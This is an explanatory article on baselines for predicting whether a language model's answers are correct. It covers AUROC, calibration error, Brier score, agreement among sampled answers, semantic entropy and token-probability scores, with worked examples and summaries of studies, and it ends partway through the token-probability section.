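# Baselines for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

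## Predicting whether an answer is correct

A correctness predictor scores each of a language model's answers, and the score should be higher when the answer is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader can't tell them apart by tone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's scores show which of its answers are wrong, that model is much more useful. The paper also examines the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None reported how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, though the paper presents this check as an illustration and not a full survey.

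Anyone who wants such a score therefore has to build one or take one from the research literature, where the subject is called "uncertainty quantification" or "confidence estimation". New methods appear constantly, each with a claimed gain over a simpler method, called the comparator or baseline. The size of the gain depends as much on the baseline as on the new method.

Testing a predictor requires an answer, the predictor's score for that answer, and a label marking the answer right or wrong. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats any system that assigns a confidence to a question and response as a predictor, whether it is a prompt, a small classifier or a second language model. The label comes from a grader, which compares letters on a multiple-choice exam and runs unit tests on a programming task. For free text, the grader is often another language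 model that is given the reference answer. Xiao and colleagues used this method to grade responses that averaged 198 tokens (words or pieces of words). Graders also make mistakes, and if those mistakes correlate with answer length, a predictor that relies on length will appear more accurate than it is.

The simplest use of a score is abstention, where the system withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. The system can also send low-scoring cases to a person or a larger model, or draw several answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. These uses require different properties of the score. A threshold of 0.9 only makes sense if about nine in ten answers that score 0.9 are correct. If a reviewer has time for only fifty cases out of a thousand, the scores only need to put the cases in the right order. Choosing among samples requires the right order among answers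 to one question, so a score that reflects only the question's difficulty doesn't help, because it is the same for every candidate.

The answers most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth sending to a larger model. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models on 200 questions in four bands of difficulty. GPT-5.4 was 46 percentage points more accurate in the second-hardest band but only 33 points more accurate in the hardest, where it still got two-thirds of the questions wrong. In the easiest band, it did slightly worse than the smaller models.

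### Uncertainty, confidence and difficulty

Papers in this field often run together three quantities that can come apart.

A model's uncertainty is the spread of answers it would give to a question. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) writes uncertainty as U(x), a function of the input x alone, and confidence as C(x, y), a function of the input and one particular answer y. In one of its examples, the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the three sampled answers are "Olympia", a longer sentence that also names Olympia, and "Corinth". The spread is two meanings in three samples, whichever answer the system gives the user. Confidence is higher for Olympia, which appears in two samples, than for Corinth, which appears in one.

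High uncertainty need not mean error either. Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game was played in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season, so a model that wavers between the two is uncertain but right either way. They concluded from their experiments that confidence is a more reliable guide than uncertainty to whether a given response is correct. However, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that much of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable, and does the same. Because usage varies, it is safer to judge what a score measures by its inputs than by its name.

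Difficulty is a property of a question relative to a group of solvers. Bao and colleagues measure it as the share of a group of language models that get the question wrong. Two of their cases, both from the small open model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, show how much difficulty can differ from the other two quantities. One problem gives √(x+2) = 2 and asks for (x+2)². Only one of eight models missed it, yet Qwen3-8B got the original wording wrong, although it gave the correct option on all seven rewordings. Six of the eight models missed a problem about complex numbers that Qwen3-8B got right, but of its answers to seven rewordings, two were correct, three were wrong in the same way and two were unreadable.

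Across two mathematics datasets, the rank correlation between question difficulty and semantic entropy (the entropy of sampled answers after grouping by meaning) averaged about 0.51. Because of this correlation, a score can seem to predict whether an answer is correct when it mostly separates easy questions from hard ones.

### Measuring a predictor

For example, a model might give five answers, three correct ones with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones with scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

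AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a right answer picked at random has a higher score than a wrong answer picked at random. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula with ties at half credit:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the score of the right answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one. Three right answers (0.9, 0.8 and 0.4) and two wrong ones (0.7 and 0.3) make six pairs. The right answers at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both wrong ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.3. The right answer therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

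Calibration is how closely scores, read as probabilities, match the observed rate of correct answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. For example, suppose five answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the bins are split at 0.5. If two of the three answers in the upper bin are correct, its mean score is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.67, a gap of 0.13. If one of the two answers in the lower bin is correct, its mean score is 0.35 and its accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is then 0.14. A long-standing criticism of ECE is that its value depends on how the bins are chosen.

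The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score given to an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. Here it is 0.99 / 5, or about 0.20.

Coverage is the share of answers that the system returns when it is allowed to withhold the rest. Accuracy at a fixed coverage is the share of those returned answers that are right. At 60% coverage, the system keeps the top three of the five answers, and two of those are right, so accuracy is 67%, compared with 60% with no selection. Coverage also has a second sense in this literature. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for formal guarantees about sets of candidate answers or decisions to abstain.

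Squaring every score gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16 for the right answers and 0.49 and 0.09 for the wrong ones. The table compares the squared scores with the original scores and with a predictor that gives every answer 0.6, the model's overall accuracy.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score | Accuracy at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Squared | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 67% |
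| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 60% on average |

Squaring the scores preserves their order, so AUROC and accuracy at fixed coverage don't change, while both calibration measures get worse. Doubling the scores has the same effect. The correct answers now score 1.8, 1.6 and 0.8 and the incorrect ones 1.4 and 0.6. Three of these scores are above 1 and so can't be probabilities, but AUROC is still 0.83. Capping the doubled scores at 1 would lower AUROC to 0.67, because it creates two ties between correct and incorrect answers. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes an extreme case in which no confidence exceeds 0.001 but AUROC is perfect.

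The constant score in the last row fails in the opposite way. It has perfect ECE but can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this flaw in ECE and note that the Brier score avoids it, because only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimize the Brier score.

Accuracy, meaning how often a yes-or-no prediction of correctness comes true, can be high even for a predictor that ignores the question and answer. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, so a predictor that calls every answer right would be accurate about 79% of the time. One of their untrained baselines, a model's probability of replying "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, reached 78.9%. Its AUROC of 0.707 shows that it did carry information about correctness,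 even though its accuracy was almost the same as that of always predicting "right".

Ranking and calibration also part ways on real data:

- In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a study on medical exam questions and case vignettes, a system named Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.811 while its ECE was 0.331, the result of marked overconfidence. The model GPT-6 Luna erred towards caution. A threshold of 0.90 held back 37 of its answers in Spanish and 45 in English, of which only three and four were wrong.
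- Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The probability of the written answer had the better AUROC (0.838 against 0.786), and a hybrid of that probability with agreement among samples had the better ECE (0.081 against 0.104). The winner depends on the column one reads.
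- Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, evaluated 80 models and likewise found that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is less useful than calibration error in deployment, where somebody has to act on the confidence value. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for comparing predictors, because the confidence a model states in words is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. AUROC seems better for comparisons, since rescaling can't fix a bad ranking but can easily correct a bad scale if some labelled answers are available. When Xiao and colleagues moved a predictor from MMLU to the trivia questions of TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.105. Rescaling with 5% of the new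 data cut the ECE to 0.031, and AUROC stayed at 0.896.

Five answers are far too few for a stable AUROC, so reports need confidence intervals. In a test set with many questions, nearly all pairs of right and wrong answers come from different questions (99% on average in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026)). A high pooled AUROC may therefore reflect little more than the difference between easy and hard questions.

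### Levels of access

The information a predictor can use depends on what the model's owner exposes. Ou and colleagues divide methods into black-box, which need only the written output, and white-box, which need information from inside the model. This division is too coarse for choosing baselines. Tao and colleagues call token probabilities a black-box method in their abstract but mark them as not black-box in their taxonomy. Both labels are reasonable, because some commercial services return these probabilities and others do not.

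| Access | What it provides | Comparators it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The question and any number of written answers | Agreement among samples, stated confidence, hedging words, answer length, visible features of the question |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token the model wrote | Sequence log-probability (the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities), entropy of the next-token distribution |
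| Hidden states | The model's internal activations, usually available only with open weights | Probes, which are small classifiers on those activations and need labels as well |
| Labelled examples | Earlier answers with the grader's marks | Rescaled scores, trained predictors of any kind, estimates of question difficulty from past results |

Cost cuts across these levels. Stated confidence takes one generation, while agreement takes as many as one cares to pay for.

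Baselines also differ in whether they use labels, and it is easy to forget to compare a trained predictor with a baseline that had them. On Llama3.1-8B's MMLU answers, the untrained yes-or-no query of Xiao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.807. A model they trained on Llama's own graded answers reached 0.857, and one they trained on the graded answers of eight models reached 0.890. The eight-model version gains 0.083 over the untrained query and 0.033 over the model trained on Llama's answers alone. Only the smaller gain measures the value of the other models' graded answers.

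### The two jobs of a comparator

A baseline can show whether a method is worth using or whether it measures what its inventors claim, and the two purposes require opposite choices of baseline.

To show that a new method is worth using, it should be compared with the strongest low-compute alternative that has the same access to the model. If counting matching samples works as well, the new method is unnecessary. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, a preprint on open-weight models, predicted whether a model would succeed while it was still reasoning. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, verbal markers such as signs of self-correction beat the standard baselines by 0.110 AUROC. Their lead fell to 0.069 against a stronger baseline, a classifier that used features from the same partial text.

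Finding out what a method measures requires a baseline that lacks the information the method is supposed to use. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes such a baseline for agents that carry out tasks over many steps. Its "difficulty oracle" ranks each run by the failure rate of the task, without using the steps of the run. The oracle reached an AUROC of 0.945, but scored exactly 0.5 between failed and successful runs of the same task because it gives both the same score. It could not be deployed, because its failure rates include the outcome of the run it scores. The predictors that used the steps had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752, which fell to between 0.498 and 0.542 within a task, so most of their apparent skill was knowledge of which tasks are hard. That knowledge is still useful for abstention, but it does not support a claim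 to detect a run going wrong.

Xiao and colleagues trained predictors on three sets of inputs: the question alone, the question and the chosen letter, and the question and the full response. Adding the letter raised accuracy by 7 points for the predictor that had eight models' records and by 4 points for the one that had a single model's. Adding the wording of the response raised it further. Comparing successive predictors shows how much each kind of information contributes, which a single comparison with a weak baseline cannot do.

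A stronger baseline can weaken a claim about a probe without refuting it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a preprint, tests whether a probe on hidden states can predict correctness before the model has stated its answer. The probe's gain over token log-probabilities alone was large, but it shrank to about 0.05 when the baseline also included six simple facts about the question, such as prompt length and the depth of the required proof. The analysis plan, fixed in advance, counts a gain of that size as unresolved. However, when comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe picked the right one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question facts together. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one 78% of the time, so a rule based only on timing would get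 78% of those pairs right. The probe has to beat that timing baseline next.

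## Agreement among sampled answers

Agreement is the share of a model's sampled answers that match the answer it returns. It requires nothing but text, so anyone who can put the same question to a model several times can compute it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the question to the model K times at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the model gives much the same answer every time.
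2. Reduce each response to its final answer, and group the answers that mean the same thing. On a multiple-choice exam this means reading off the letter. In mathematics it means treating 0.5 and 1/2 as one answer.
3. Pick the answer to return, and divide the number of samples that match it by K.

The returned answer is usually the most common one among the K samples. Some studies instead return the model's answer at temperature zero and count how many of the samples match it.

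Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method as self-consistency in 2022 to get more questions right. A majority vote discards mistakes if faulty chains of reasoning end in many different answers and sound ones end in the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that people only later began using the size of the majority as a confidence score. They now use this score to decide which questions to send to a larger model, how many samples to draw and when to abstain.

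Voting picks the right answer when that answer is the most common one. Agreement is useful as a confidence score if large majorities are right more often than small ones. If the vote went six to four on every question in a test, voting might still raise accuracy, but agreement would always be 0.6 and couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Agreement and entropy in ten samples

Suppose ten samples give answer A six times, B twice, and C and D once each. The system returns A with an agreement of 0.6. The entropy of the sampled answers uses the whole split:

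H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.09 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 when all are identical to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all are different. If the four samples that did not give A had all given B, agreement would still be 0.6 but entropy would fall to 0.67. If they had given four different answers, entropy would rise to 1.23.

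Entropy is the same whichever answer the system returns, whereas agreement would fall to 0.2 if it returned B.

With two samples, agreement has only two possible values: 1 if they match and 0.5 if they don't. Many pairs of right and wrong answers therefore tie, and each tie counts as only half a correctly ranked pair in AUROC. Suppose the two samples match for 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The right answer scores higher in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and ties in 38%, so AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. Ten samples allow ten values of agreement, from 0.1 to 1, which breaks many of those ties. A new method that beats two-sample agreement may therefore not beat ten-sample agreement.

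### Free text

Two sentences can give the same answer in different words, so matching strings would understate agreement. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a grouping rule in which two answers are equivalent if an entailment model judges that each follows from the other. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would be equivalent as answers to the same question, but "Paris" and "Paris or Lyon" would not, because "Paris" doesn't follow from "Paris or Lyon". The method usually takes ten samples at a temperature of 0.5.

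SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, also uses only text. It compares a response with further samples from the same model and treats inconsistency as a sign of hallucination.

Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors that don't arise when the answers are option letters or numbers. If the judging model separates two paraphrases, the entropy is too high, and if it merges two different answers, the entropy is too low. A poor result for semantic entropy may therefore come from bad grouping or from a model that repeats its mistakes.

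### Agreement is not the pass rate

The pass rate is the share of samples that are correct. It is easy to confuse with agreement because both are computed from the same K samples, but only the pass rate requires an answer key. In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) sample 30 answers, compute the pass rate by comparing them with the reference answer, and train a model to predict it from the question alone or from the question and part of an answer.

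In the example, agreement is 0.6 whichever answer is correct, but the pass rate is 0.6 if A is correct and 0.2 if B is correct. Agreement equals the pass rate when the most common answer is correct. When that answer is wrong, agreement is usually higher than the pass rate and never lower, because no other answer has more samples.

Computing a pass rate requires knowing the correct answer, so a system cannot use it as a predictor. But the pass rate is a good measure of how difficult a question is for a particular model.

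### The case against agreement as a baseline

Han and colleagues left self-consistency out of their comparison for two reasons. First, they argue that how often a model gives an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. In their example, a model answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight samples out of ten, so self-consistency would give this wrong answer a confidence of 0.8. Second, they considered the comparison unfair because self-consistency needs several passes to score an answer, while their own method and, they write, all the other baselines need only one.

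Agreement scores can be poorly calibrated, but that doesn't justify leaving agreement out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and rescaling can correct the calibration later. Agreement is informative if answers with a score of 0.8 are right more often than answers with a score of 0.4, even if some answers at 0.8 are wrong, as happens with any imperfect predictor.

The extra computation is a better objection, but the comparison can include it as a number. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 and made the same number of errors. A system that already votes can compute the agreement score without more sampling.

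Han and colleagues' comparison also included semantic entropy, which itself needs several samples. Among the four baselines that scored a finished answer, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The new method's AUROC was 0.014 to 0.138 higher than semantic entropy's. On exams and numerical problems, they could have used the same samples to measure simple agreement, but the published results don't show whether it would have narrowed the new method's lead.

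### Errors that appear in every sample

Checking for agreement can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues call this a self-consistent error. They took wrong answers a model gave at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples for each question at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent only if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer.

They then built two test sets for each model and dataset, with equal numbers of wrong answers. In one set every wrong answer was self-consistent, and in the other none was. The experiment covered four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. On SciQ with Llama3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the set without self-consistent errors and 0.46 on the set with them. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the corresponding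 ranges were 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.36 to 0.54.

The low figures follow largely from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. If the samples were unanimous on every question answered wrongly, each wrong answer has an entropy at or near zero, the most confident score possible. A right answer can match that score but hardly ever get a more confident one. If 80% of the right answers were also unanimous, AUROC would be half of 0.8, or 0.40. An AUROC of 0.46 on this test set therefore doesn't mean that semantic entropy is worse than chance in ordinary use, where samples agree on some wrong answers and disagree on others.

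Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, which agreement between samples can't detect, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors that varied between samples. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Another predictor can also help most on self-consistent errors. The AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same dataset fell by only 0.06 to 0.14 on these errors, while that of semantic entropy fell by 0.33 to 0.47. A comparison that pools all errors can hide the probe's advantage, so results for unanimous answers are worth reporting separately.

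### Agreement on hard exams

Ding's preprint tests agreement on harder questions, using samples collected as coursework in a graduate computer science course. The 53 participants ran GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions on two benchmarks, with 50 samples per question and a total of 265,000 samples. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999.

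In the twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the Spearman rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this positive but weak. However, a correlation with a right-or-wrong label can't reach 1 even if the ranking is perfect. If a share p of the answers is right and no scores tie, then

ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

When half the answers are right, a perfect ranking gives a correlation of only 0.87. Ding's lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, where 48% of majority answers were right, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. The highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, where 32% were right, corresponds to about 0.87. Both AUROC estimates are somewhat too high because of ties, but agreement still ranged from a poor predictor to a good one within a single study.

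The model with the most agreement was not the most accurate. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, the figures were 62% and 36%. The same threshold can therefore give different error rates for different models, so anyone using one has to set it separately for each model.

The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini version's did (0.89 against 0.82 on average), although both models got 48% right. This test was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for the larger model.

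An exploratory check on three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, 0.94, but got 58% right, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet.

On a multiple-choice exam, a model's sampled answers may also agree because the model favours certain option positions. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 under each of two random orders. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini, although the confidence intervals overlap, and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The majority answer had the same content in all orders for 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time,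 whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected if they chose all four letters equally often.

A fairer test of agreement on such exams would shuffle the options for every sample and count matching content instead of matching letters. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) applies a related idea to the whole prompt by changing its structure and measuring how consistently a model answers each multiple-choice question. It distinguishes errors that persist across prompts from randomness.

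Rewording doesn't expose every error either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. In that study, 60% of all errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across rewordings that kept the meaning. The models got about 90% of the questions right, so these errors were only about 6% of all answers.

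Comparing two models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on this is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong. Given how often each model chose each letter, they would have matched by chance on 38% of such questions.

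The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, while Ding used an exam with three wrong options per question and counted only the questions that both models missed. A second model can catch many of the first one's repeated errors on short factual questions, but two models that agree on a hard exam question may still both be wrong.

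### When the vote makes things worse

Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, then compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote among 64 on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The paper has a single author, and a workshop accepted its first version.

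Taking a vote among sampled answers pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If 30% of the samples are right and 50% share one wrong answer, a vote among 64 samples is almost never right. If the right answer is the most common one, with 50% of the samples, the vote raises accuracy on that question from 50% to nearly 100%.

A vote accuracy of 36.9% means that a wrong answer won on about 63% of questions. Each of those questions loses accuracy unless none of its samples was right, so the share of questions that lose accuracy is close to the vote's error rate. This matters for any system that uses agreement to choose among samples, because on the questions that lose accuracy, agreement ranks a wrong answer above the right one.

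It doesn't follow that agreement fails to separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. For this purpose Bahuguna reports how often the majority answer was right at three levels of agreement:

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Majority right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
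| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, the majority answer was right on 52.5% of questions with high agreement and on about 30% of the rest. Agreement is therefore useful for ranking Qwen's answers, but reading an agreement of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would be badly misleading. For Llama, agreement shows no relation to correctness. But Llama's single-sample accuracy was 27.3%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so there was little knowledge for any predictor to detect.

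Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to vote. The rule returned the majority answer among eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise took a vote among 64. For Qwen, it reached 36.8% accuracy, almost the same as voting with 64 samples every time, and used 40.4 samples per question on average. The rule saved samples but didn't identify the questions that voting harms. Bahuguna found no explanation for this and left it as an open problem.

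### Reasoning makes errors repeat

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a September 2026 preprint by Althoubi, tests whether models repeat their errors more or less often when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Comparing two different models can't settle this, because they usually differ in training data and size as well. Althoubi therefore uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched off, so that the same weights answer with and without a reasoning chain. Althoubi counts each setting as a separate model and adds two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason, and two Gemma-3 models, which don't, for a total of eight.

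The five benchmarks contain 1,171 problems: 500 from MATH-500, 90 from AIME, 83 from another mathematics competition called AMC, 198 from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Each model answered every problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6, which gave 74,944 samples. The grader checked for exact matches between numbers or option letters, without using a judging model.

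Answers that match none of the options complicate any count of this kind. Before Althoubi removed them, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on the four-option exam. Ding counts unreadable answers as wrong, while Bahuguna drops them before the vote, so agreement scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

Althoubi measures repetition with a collision index, which is the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random for the same problem give the same answer. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

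C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose B is correct in the earlier example, where the samples split 6, 2, 1 and 1. The eight wrong samples then split 6, 1 and 1, and the index is 30/56, or 0.54. If A is correct, the four wrong samples split 2, 1 and 1, and the index is 2/12, or 0.17. Althoubi averages the index over all problems on which a model gave at least two wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
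|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero. The evidence that reasoning raises the index comes from the consistent increases rather than from any single benchmark.

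Reasoning also changes which problems are included in the average. Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 117 MATH-500 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it, and those 25 may be unusually hard. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems with at least two wrong answers in both settings, and excluded AMC with Qwen3-32B because only seven problems remained. The index rose in all nine remaining comparisons, with a median increase of 0.124, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the effect.

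Althoubi offers this result as the explanation for the failure that Bahuguna reported. It can't be the whole explanation, because both of Bahuguna's models were instruction-tuned and had no reasoning mode, yet their errors were still concentrated enough that agreement failed to predict correctness.

Reasoning made errors repeat more often, but it also left far fewer problems on which a repeated error could win the vote. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

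Agreement remained a good predictor both with and without reasoning. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and 0.939 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, and 0.952 and 0.956 without. On the other four benchmarks combined, it was 0.805 and 0.830 with reasoning, and 0.869 and 0.893 without. The more concentrated errors with reasoning thus lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. Some of the combined AUROC probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, because results on single exams were often lower. On GPQA Diamond, for example, AUROC for Qwen3-8B with reasoning was only 0.742.

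Part of the weakness on multiple-choice exams comes from lucky guesses, which no score computed from the model's own output can tell from unlucky ones. Althoubi works out an upper limit for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. Let a be its accuracy and c the chance of a lucky guess. The share of questions it knows is then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), where K no longer means the number of samples. The highest possible AUROC is

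K/a + ½ (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond, where c is 0.25. By this formula, it could answer 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were guesses, and no predictor could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605. The limit is only approximate because real models also have partial knowledge, but it is a reason not to compare an AUROC from a four-option exam directly with one from open-ended mathematics.

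In Althoubi's study, agreement was the strongest single predictor overall. A trained combination of six predictors, including agreement, beat it by 0.012 on average when the test included the benchmark used for training. On the other four benchmarks, there was no average gain (−0.0003). Agreement required a lot of computation, however. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per answer, so eight samples took about 50,000 tokens per problem. With reasoning off, the average was 1,405 tokens per answer. A new predictor that only matched eight-sample agreement, but used one response, would save seven-eighths of the tokens.

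## Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and users can also ask it how confident it is in an answer. Both methods need only one response, sometimes with a short follow-up question, so they take far less compute than measuring agreement among several samples. They are the obvious baselines for any new predictor that uses a single response.

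### Scores from token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. Let pᵢ be the probability of the token it wrote at step i, and L the number of tokens in the answer. Four scores follow:

- The sequence log-probability is ℓ = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L. Its exponential is the sequence probability, the product of all the pᵢ.
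- The per-token average is ℓ/L, and perplexity is exp(−ℓ/L). A lower perplexity means more confidence, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens at every step.
- Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step. The entropy at step i is Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the score is the average of Hᵢ over the L steps.
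- The answer-token probability is the pᵢ of the one token that carries the answer, such as the option letter in an exam.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, once as a single word and once as a sentence. The model gives the single-word answer "Canberra" with a probability of 0.5. Its sentence is "The capital is Canberra", in which each word is one token and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.5. To simplify the entropy calculation, assume only one other token was possible at each step.

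| Score | "Canberra" | "The capital is Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | −0.69 | −0.98 |
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Per-token average | −0.69 | −0.24 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model is equally unsure of the city in both answers, but the sentence has the worse sequence probability and the better perplexity.

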